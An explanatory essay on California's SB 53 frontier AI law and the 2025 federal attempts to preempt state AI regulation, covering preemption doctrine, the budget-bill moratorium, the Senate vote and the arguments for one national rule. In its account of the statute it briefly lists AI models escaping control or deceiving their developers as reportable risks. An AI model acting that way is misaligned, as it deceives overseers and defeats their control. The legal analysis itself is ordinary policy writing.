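# Federal Preemption Pressure and California's SB 53

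## SB 53 and the ways federal law can override a state law

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers the most powerful AI models and the companies that build them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. While California's legislators were writing it, members of Congress and the White House were looking for ways to stop states from regulating AI at all. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption.

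A company's duties under the act depend on its size. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk, guard the models against theft, and handle models that only their own staff use. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control, and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people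 or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The act lists the topics a framework must cover and lets the company decide what to say about each, but the company must then do what its framework says. The act also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. Smaller developers give basic facts, such as intended uses and languages, and large ones add summaries of their risk assessments.

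All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury; harm from a realized catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's deception of its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers may not silence or punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act, but this protection does not cover contractors. The state's Attorney General can sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million per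 violation. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine. The act also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, once the legislature funds the planning.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had carried a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It covered models that used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed safety protocols and a working shutdown capability before training began, could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have had to hire outside auditors. Penalties started at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025)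 quotes at length, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and costliest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions. He did not object to California acting alone, which he thought "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the report, but the final text requires no independent audit.

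### Express, conflict and field preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must apply it over a state law that contradicts it. Deciding whether a federal law displaces a state one is less simple. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides the Supreme Court's cases into a few kinds, all of which depend on what Congress intended.

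In express preemption, Congress writes the override into the statute. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enacting laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court has held that the provision blocks state guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares.

How much state law such a clause overrides can depend on a couple of words. The Court reads "related to" broadly. It reads "covering" in the railroad safety statute more narrowly, so a federal rule displaces state rules only if it substantially subsumes the same subject. Other statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, which defeats a state rule even when a company could easily obey both. Under a "covering" clause, a federal rule on incident reporting might leave SB 53's safety framework requirements in place, while a ban on state laws "related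 to" the safety of frontier models would probably override the whole act. Congress can also add a savings clause, which shields some state laws from the override.

Conflict preemption can apply even if the federal law has no preemption clause. It applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. In the Supreme Court's example, a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil would override a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. It also applies when a state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. In 2000, the Court rejected a state-law claim against Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag. Honda could have obeyed both sets of rules by fitting one, but the claim conflicted with federal regulators' deliberate decision to give manufacturers a choice of restraints.

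Field preemption goes further, invalidating even state laws that agree with federal ones. It applies where federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts infer there is no room for state law. In 2012, the Court struck down an Arizona law on this ground. The law had made it a state crime to break a federal rule requiring foreigners to carry registration papers.

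Judges are slow to find that Congress has occupied a field, and a long and detailed federal scheme is not enough to show it. Even when Congress has occupied a field, states can still regulate outside it. Only the federal government regulates nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court let California restrict new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. The Court sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues find that it has applied this presumption inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have stopped using the presumption when the federal statute contains an express preemption clause.

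Each of these doctrines applies only when there is a relevant federal law. In 2025 Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier developers, and *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as filling a void Congress had left. That year's preemption debate was about laws Congress might pass.

### Moratoriums, floors and ceilings

Those possible laws differed in what they would put in place of the state rules. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, as in federal hazardous-waste law. A federal ceiling is a national rule that states may not exceed. Congress imposed one in 2016, less than a month after Vermont began to require labels on genetically modified food, when it barred such state requirements and substituted a much weaker national standard. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their laws for a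 period of years and puts no federal rule in their place. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) is about a ten-year moratorium that the Senate struck from a budget bill on 1 July 2025.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident. If Congress set a 30-day deadline as a floor, California could keep its own because it is stricter. If Congress set the 30 days as a ceiling, the federal deadline would replace California's. Under a moratorium, Congress would set no deadline and California could not enforce its own, so the duty to report would lapse until the moratorium ended.

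The terms politicians use tend to hide these differences. "National standard" and "federal framework" can mean a floor or a ceiling, and by late 2025 advocates of preemption were often using "federal framework" as a softer name for overriding the states. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, asked for a strong federal floor that would prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI and leave states free to act. A federal law can also combine the two approaches. When Congress overrode state rules on car emissions in 1967, it allowed only California, which had set limits first, to apply for a waiver to keep its own. SB 53 itself overrides local law, canceling any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

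A moratorium is historically unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed a century of new technologies and found that Congress does not usually displace state law without supplying a federal rule. They also see a constitutional problem. Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures, and on their reading of the case law it cannot keep states out of a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private parties in it. Adkins and colleagues leave somewhat more room for a moratorium. The airline clause looks like an order to the states, but the Court treats it as giving airlines a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. The drafters of a moratorium could try to give AI developers a similar right, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it without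 accompanying federal rules.

### Money and executive orders

Congress can also use funding to influence state law. The Constitution's Spending Clause lets it attach conditions to the money it gives states, and the conditions need not concern how the state spends that money. The standard example is the drinking age, which Congress raised to 21 across the country by withholding a share of highway funds from states that set it lower. Such a condition does not preempt state law, because a state can keep its law by turning down the money.

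The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) sets out four limits on Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money. Congress must state the condition clearly enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to, since the Supreme Court treats the arrangement much like a contract. The condition must be reasonably related to the purpose of the money. Congress may offer a state an incentive but may not coerce it, so it may not tie funds that states have come to depend on to a new kind of requirement. The condition also may not require a state to violate another part of the Constitution, such as the protection of free speech. When a federal agency adds the condition, it must also stay within the authority Congress has delegated to it, because the power to spend belongs to Congress.

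Because preemption depends on Congress, a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. An executive order announces policy and directs federal officials, but it is not a statute and gives those officials no new powers. An agency's regulations can preempt state law, but only where Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) applies this reasoning to President Trump's order against state AI laws, signed on 11 December 2025, and concludes that the order did not and could not preempt any of them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) agrees, on the grounds that the Constitution gives the president no such power and Congress has not delegated it.

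An order can still direct government lawyers to sue states, tell agencies to look for grants they may lawfully withhold, and ask Congress for a statute. Bullock thinks the threat to grants could influence states the most. Even a state with a good case might drop an AI bill if the dispute could hold up its broadband money for years. Small rural states would feel more pressure because they need that money more than California or New York does.

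Even before a federal law exists, state legislators who expect one may delay a bill to avoid wasted work, or they may hurry to pass it. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that acting early can show that an approach is workable, and that having rules already in place can strengthen a state's position when Congress negotiates exemptions. A sponsor may also ask less of companies, so that critics have less reason to cite the bill as an example of burdensome state law, or may include clauses that give way to federal rules, as SB 53's drafters did.

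The effect of the preemption threat is hard to see in the finished statute. SB 53 requires far less of developers than SB 1047 did, but that could reflect an effort to avoid federal preemption, an effort to avoid another veto from Governor Newsom, or both. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, little more than three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and business groups pressed for changes until the final week. The question is how far the threat of preemption changed the bill's timing, requirements and wording, and how much of that would have happened even if Congress had shown no interest in the subject.

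## The attempts in Washington to stop state AI laws in 2025

Congress took up a moratorium on state AI laws in the spring of 2025. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to a May 2024 blog post in which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium". The fight over SB 1047 that summer probably won it more supporters. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for federal preemption. Google wanted a national framework for frontier models to replace the state laws, and OpenAI wanted a purely voluntary one. TechNet, a trade group whose members include both companies, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed.

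Even some supporters of preemption thought Congress would have to offer the states something in return. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". But by June he was a leading House advocate of a provision to preempt state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place.

### The ten-year ban in the House budget bill

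House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state and local AI laws in section 43201 of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The same section set aside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the section on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, according to The National Law Review's *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

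The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text of the ban, which covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". House Republicans added the interstate commerce wording after the committee vote. Any data system, hardware, tool or utility that used AI even in part counted as an AI system. States could still pass AI laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought few would bother if they could not enforce them (*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*).

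Some laws were exempt. A state could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty, another late addition. It could also enforce a law that cleared the way for AI, provided the law met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, or streamlining procedures such as permits in a way that helped people adopt it.
- It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI, for example about design, documentation or liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
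- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and". Read literally, the exemption protected a general law only if its main purpose was also to promote AI, which is true of hardly any. A state defending any other general law would have had to argue that it did not regulate AI in the first place. Supporters of the moratorium read the conditions more generously. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Kevin Frazier and Thierer, 2025) lists each as a separate exception, so that an ordinary consumer protection law would survive because it applies to everyone.

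The ban threatened 20 existing AI laws in California and 30 proposals then before the legislature, according to the news site The Markup. SB 53 was one of the bills pending that year.

### How SB 53 would have fared under the House text

If the House text had become law on 4 July 2025, when Trump signed the budget bill, the ban would have lasted until July 2035. Newsom could still have signed SB 53 in September 2025, but California could not have enforced the law's main duties.

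The House text would have made SB 53's safety framework requirement unenforceable. California's best argument would have been that the duty to publish and follow a framework falls on companies, while the text covered the regulation of models and systems. But the text listed documentation and taxation among the forbidden requirements "on" AI models. Since a model cannot keep records or pay tax, the drafters must have meant to include duties that companies owe because of their models. Even Frazier and Thierer, who expected courts to read the ban narrowly if its wording was ambiguous, thought it would at least cover AI-specific rules on performance and documentation.

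Neither exemption would have protected SB 53, because its purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, not to speed the adoption of AI, and its fines are civil. No federal law required the frameworks either. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, expects that a court would not consider SB 53 "generally applicable", because it imposes new requirements specifically on AI companies. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Iskandar Haykel, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI safety. Haykel's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigned against the moratorium, but this reading fits the text. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53's requirement for transparency reports on new models as well as its requirement for frameworks.

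A framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. California had a better case here, because it could have argued that a model that never left the company had not "entered into interstate commerce". A company with offices in several states might have answered that its staff used the model across state lines. The House text did not define the phrase, so a court would have had to decide.

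The duty to report critical safety incidents would have been unenforceable too. The exemption for laws that promote AI covered laws that streamlined "reporting procedures", but SB 53 creates a new duty to report. The Office of Emergency Services could still have accepted voluntary reports, but the Attorney General could not have sued a company for hiding an incident. California might have been able to get around this by making it a crime to hide an incident, because the House text would then have let the state prosecute a company for conduct that it could not punish with a civil fine.

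It is arguable whether the federal proposal would have blocked SB 53's whistleblower protection, which governs how a company treats its employees rather than how its models are designed or perform. If Frazier and Thierer were right that each condition was a separate exception, California could have argued that the protection was exempt because it imposed no requirement on AI models. If a law had to meet all three conditions, the protection would have failed, since its purpose is not to promote AI. California would then have had to show that a rule about employees does not regulate AI models at all. It could have cited the presumption that protects the states' traditional powers, though some courts no longer apply it to express preemption clauses. California's argument would have been weakened by the fact that SB 53 protects only people who work for frontier developers, and only when they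 report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act.

It is also unclear whether the moratorium would have blocked private lawsuits. The House text barred enforcement by a "State or political subdivision", and an employee who sues over retaliation is neither. Cantwell nevertheless assumed in her summary that the moratorium would block private lawsuits, including those that some states let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes bring. If she was right, an employee of a frontier developer would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers workers in every industry and would very probably have survived.

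CalCompute would have survived on almost any reading of the moratorium, because the provision only sets up a planning consortium and imposes no requirements on companies. Even if a court had found that it regulated AI, California could have argued that its purpose was to help people build and use the technology. Haykel thought the moratorium was unlikely to void another California law, on state agencies' use of generative AI, because that law did not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. But Cantwell's office thought states could keep rules for AI they developed themselves and would lose their rules on buying commercial AI. On that view, any conditions CalCompute later set for suppliers could have been at risk.

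California would also have kept its general laws against deceptive business practices. The state could not have required developers to publish safety frameworks, but it might still have been able to sue a developer that voluntarily published one and lied in it.

### The broadband condition in the Senate

The House text was unlikely to survive the Senate's budget rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget bill can pass by a simple majority through reconciliation, but the Byrd rule lets senators object to any provision that does not affect federal spending or revenue, or affects them only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision breaks the rule, and the Senate needs 60 votes to waive it. Opponents of the moratorium argued that its real purpose was to limit the states.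 Supporters pointed to the $500 million in the same section and said that a uniform national market would raise tax revenue.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision as a condition on federal money. His version of 5 June, which the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) prints in full, added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which already had $42.45 billion to extend internet access. A state that enforced AI laws could not receive BEAD money. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes the change as an attempt to satisfy the Byrd rule. Cruz kept the ten-year period and most of the House wording but dropped the exemption for criminal penalties,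 so California could no longer have avoided the restriction by making it a crime to hide an incident.

The parliamentarian accepted the provision over the weekend of 21 June, which surprised many in Washington. One lobbyist against the moratorium told Obsolete that "shocking would be an understatement". The debate then turned to how much money states could lose. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million depended on the condition, while Cantwell believed that states could lose all $42.45 billion. On 25 June Cruz issued a revised text that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", and he described it as voluntary.

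The wording still supported Cantwell's reading. In *The AI Moratorium*, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) pointed to a clause that let the Commerce Department take back all BEAD grants, old and new, from any state that broke the pause. A state that took a small share of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could have lost all its BEAD grants. The parliamentarian reopened the review and asked for a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On 27 June she approved the provision on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new money, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported. The rewrite protected states that refused the $500 million, but those that accepted it still risked their older grants.

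Bullock and Arnold found a second problem, which the rewrite did not fix. Under the text, participating states could not enforce their AI laws, and the loss of grants was not the only penalty. Courts have let companies sue under similar wording in the airline statute. An AI developer could probably have asked a judge to block a state law, or used the moratorium as a defense when the state sued it. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Bullock and Arnold argued that this right did not belong in a budget bill, because letting outsiders sue is not a necessary condition of a grant.

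California could have kept all of SB 53 by turning down its share of the $500 million. If it had accepted the money, it would have given up enforcing the act's rules on frameworks and incident reports for a decade, and any developer it sued could have cited the deal. The condition was written largely with California and New York in mind, but it would have put the most pressure on poorer and more rural states, which regulated AI least. According to Obsolete, Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but the money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's.

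Cantwell thought states might not have even this choice. The Commerce Secretary had to approve each state's broadband plan, and Cantwell's office warned that he could withhold approval until the state took the new money. Cruz's office called this wrong, Jake Neenan (2025) reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* on 30 June, the day before the vote.

### The five-year compromise and the 99-1 vote

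By then Cruz was short of votes. Republicans could lose only three of their own, since the Vice President breaks ties, and The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) named four firm opponents: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined these four, they would have a majority to remove the provision.

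Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on child safety and the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee had passed in 2024 to stop people from using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. On 29 June the two senators agreed on a new version. The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* cut the pause to five years. It listed subjects on which states could keep general laws: child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also changed the "and" to "or", so that a general law no longer had to promote AI to qualify.

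Under the new wording, a state could keep these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a condition that removed much of the protection the wording offered. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. More than 130 organizations made the same objection in a joint statement that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. SB 53 would have gained only the shorter time limit, because it was neither a general law nor on any of the subjects that Blackburn had asked Cruz to protect.

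The deal collapsed after about a day, when Blackburn withdrew her support on the evening of 30 June and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz said on the Senate floor that Trump had thought the compromise terrific and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on China, Newsom and "radical leftwing groups", among others, but did not mention the Republican governors who had opposed the moratorium. He then withdrew the five-year text, which left the ten-year version in the bill. He suggested that many colleagues would rather not vote on the subject, so the Senate could approve Blackburn's amendment by voice, but she asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 to 1, and Cruz voted with the majority. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed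 the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

Republicans who opposed the moratorium had different reasons. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) defended the states' right to legislate until Congress passed preemptive laws, such as her Kids Online Safety Act. So she accepted preemption as long as federal protections came with it. Hawley disliked giving large technology companies special treatment. Others, including many outside the Senate, cared mainly about the powers of the states. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in opposition. About 40 state attorneys general from both parties also objected (Blackburn counted 37 and Cantwell 40).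 In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill in May, said she would vote against it if it came back with the moratorium.

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the provision was going to lose, and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Matt Brown and Matt O'Brien, 2025) quoted Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had fought the moratorium, as saying that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. The Center for American Progress, another opponent, warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous support for state AI laws. It blamed the defeat on the way Cruz had to write the provision to fit the budget rules. The Republican rebels had spoken mostly about children,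 musicians and states' rights. Hardly any of them had defended laws on catastrophic risk, so the vote was weak evidence of how they would treat a law like SB 53.

### The AI Action Plan and the September revival

Three weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opposed sending AI-related federal funds to "states with burdensome AI regulations". The plan directed the Office of Management and Budget to work with agencies that have discretion over such funds. Those agencies were to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding money, and to limit awards if the state's rules might make the funding less effective. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work under the Communications Act.

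The plan was vaguer than the Senate's condition. Cruz's text had tied a specific pot of money to a specific promise, so a state could work out what it would lose by refusing. The plan did not define "burdensome" or name any state, and it disclaimed any intent to interfere with prudent state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. Wiener could describe SB 53 as that kind of law, since it mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own safety policies. An official who disliked it could point to its fines of up to $1 million and call it burdensome. In either case, agencies had to stay within existing law, and Congress had just refused to give them a new condition to enforce.

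Cruz kept trying in Congress. In May, as Frazier and Thierer noted, he had talked of putting a ten-year moratorium into a separate bill to create an AI "sandbox". But the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced on 10 September, would instead let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that held back their products. Cruz addressed state laws in a broader document released with the bill, *A Legislative Framework for American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which listed preventing burdensome state regulation among its aims. This allowed him to pursue the waivers without settling the argument that had defeated the moratorium in July. But a separate bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, so he would have needed Democrats as well as the Republicans he had lost.

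Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a House bill on 16 September to stop states from enforcing AI laws for five years. Two days later, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer urged Congress to set a national framework itself rather than wait for judges to decide which state AI laws unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. Neither chamber had voted on any of these proposals when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

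## The case for one national rule

The scholars who made the fullest case against California regulating frontier AI objected to a state overseeing its safety, but they did not argue that the technology was harmless. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), written for the House hearing of 18 September, Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, warned that AI had made it easier to create biological weapons. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), Thierer told the same hearing that federal experts should oversee the safety of frontier models.

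The White House, Senator Cruz, Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations all favored one national rule, for overlapping reasons. They argued that companies sell frontier models across the whole country, that about a thousand AI bills threatened to impose conflicting duties on them, that national security is a federal matter, and that a state as large as California would in effect set rules for everyone. Each argument has some force, but they are stronger against stricter state bills than against SB 53.

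### One model for the whole country

Frazier told Congress that no company could afford 50 separate training runs, each of which might last months. If California required a change in training, the whole country would get the changed model, including people who can't vote in California. He pointed out that Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware.

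In R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, Frazier and Thierer called the spread of one state's rules the "California effect" and quoted President Trump's warning that without a federal standard "the most restrictive state will be the one that rules". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in September that the administration did not want California to set the rules for the country, according to The Hill's *‘We have no peers’*.

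The point about training runs applies best to a law that dictates how to build a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company can therefore train the same model as before and publish one framework for all 50 states.

Some of SB 53's effects reach beyond California. If a developer delays a release to finish a test it promised in its framework, customers in Texas wait too. California made that promise binding, although the company chose to make it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did not think any state was about to set national policy for AI as a whole, but it thought the case for federal regulation was strongest in model development, which SB 53 covers. It also thought that state experiments with transparency rules might be valuable in the near term.

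### The thousand bills

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, reported that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day, and that the vast majority were state bills. New York's RAISE Act, as it then stood, would have required a yearly outside audit. If a handful of states copied it, a lab might need different auditors applying different standards. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators the same month that he could hardly imagine how to comply with 50 sets of rules. Some Democrats also favored a national rule. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad AI law in 2024 while urging Congress to override such laws with a national approach, and he later endorsed the moratorium.

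The figure of a thousand is a poor measure of what frontier developers faced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reviewed the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* and estimated that roughly 40% were not really about AI and that roughly 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves about 60. He doubted that more than 40 or so a year mattered for frontier development. About 80% of state bills fail, so at that rate eight of the 40 would become law. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited a tracker that in July listed 56 bills setting general rules for private organizations, six of which had passed. Frazier and Thierer named only California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts as examples of states with bills aimed at frontier models themselves.

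Even a few laws could cause trouble if they contradicted each other. Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium to name state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI but did not name any conflicting laws.

Laws can be expensive to follow even when they don't contradict each other, however. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. A company could satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, but its lawyers would still have to check each event against two laws and deal with two governments. This is a nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but it doesn't threaten the business.

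The patchwork argument is also in tension with the fear that California will set the rules for the whole country. If companies adopt California's rules nationwide, they have one set of rules to follow. They face both problems only if other states add requirements that complying with SB 53 does not satisfy, such as outside audits.

Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups", according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). It is hard to see how the act would do so directly, since it covers only companies that train the very largest models. Frazier and Thierer had complained in August that the Attorney General would decide later which companies counted as large developers, but legislators removed that power before the bill passed. In Sacramento, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications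 Industry Association made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill focused on large companies when small ones might build equally dangerous models.

### National security as a federal matter

Frazier classed the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons with wars and epidemics, which he thought the founders had left to the national government. In his view, a state may not step in just because Congress has been slow. Thierer added a practical reason for federal control, that federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that state officials lack. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works with AI developers on testing, to oversee frontier models together with its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a letter to Newsom about SB 53, the Consumer Technology Association wrote that regulating a technology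 of such strategic importance should be a federal issue (CTA, 2025).

Newsom had already rejected this argument in his SB 1047 veto message, where he disagreed that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI.

Under SB 53, the developer judges whether a model is safe, and the state checks whether the developer has kept its commitments. Classified intelligence would matter most if state officials had to judge safety themselves. The act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets companies redact material to protect national security. Federal expertise is useful only if the government applies it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the Trump administration as dismissing national security concerns about AI for months before its attitude changed in spring 2026.

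The three trade groups raised a more concrete problem, which is that foreign governments might try to steal the summaries large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services. These summaries describe catastrophic risks from models the developers use internally. The act exempts them from public records law and requires the office to restrict access, but a state emergency agency may not be able to protect them well enough.

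### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. If SB 53 violated this limit, a court could strike it down even without a federal AI statute.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) divided the doctrine into three rules in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz. A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state ones. It may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test courts call *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case. It also may not control conduct that occurs entirely outside its borders. They thought several state AI proposals might break the second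 and third rules.

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. The state imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that all nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws with effects outside the state. The Court upheld California's law five to four. Three of the five justices in the majority thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral benefits, and the other two thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. But six justices accepted *Pike* balancing in some form, so the test survives.

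SB 53 applies the same duties to every frontier developer, and many of the leading ones are in California, so it does not favor Californian companies. This matters because the Congressional Research Service expects that, after *Ross*, challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

The argument about conduct outside the state is a little stronger. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained and does not mention where the training took place. A company that trained its models in Seattle and did no business in California would have the best case. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 federal appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the price of drug sales in other states, but SB 53 does not set the price or terms of any sale.

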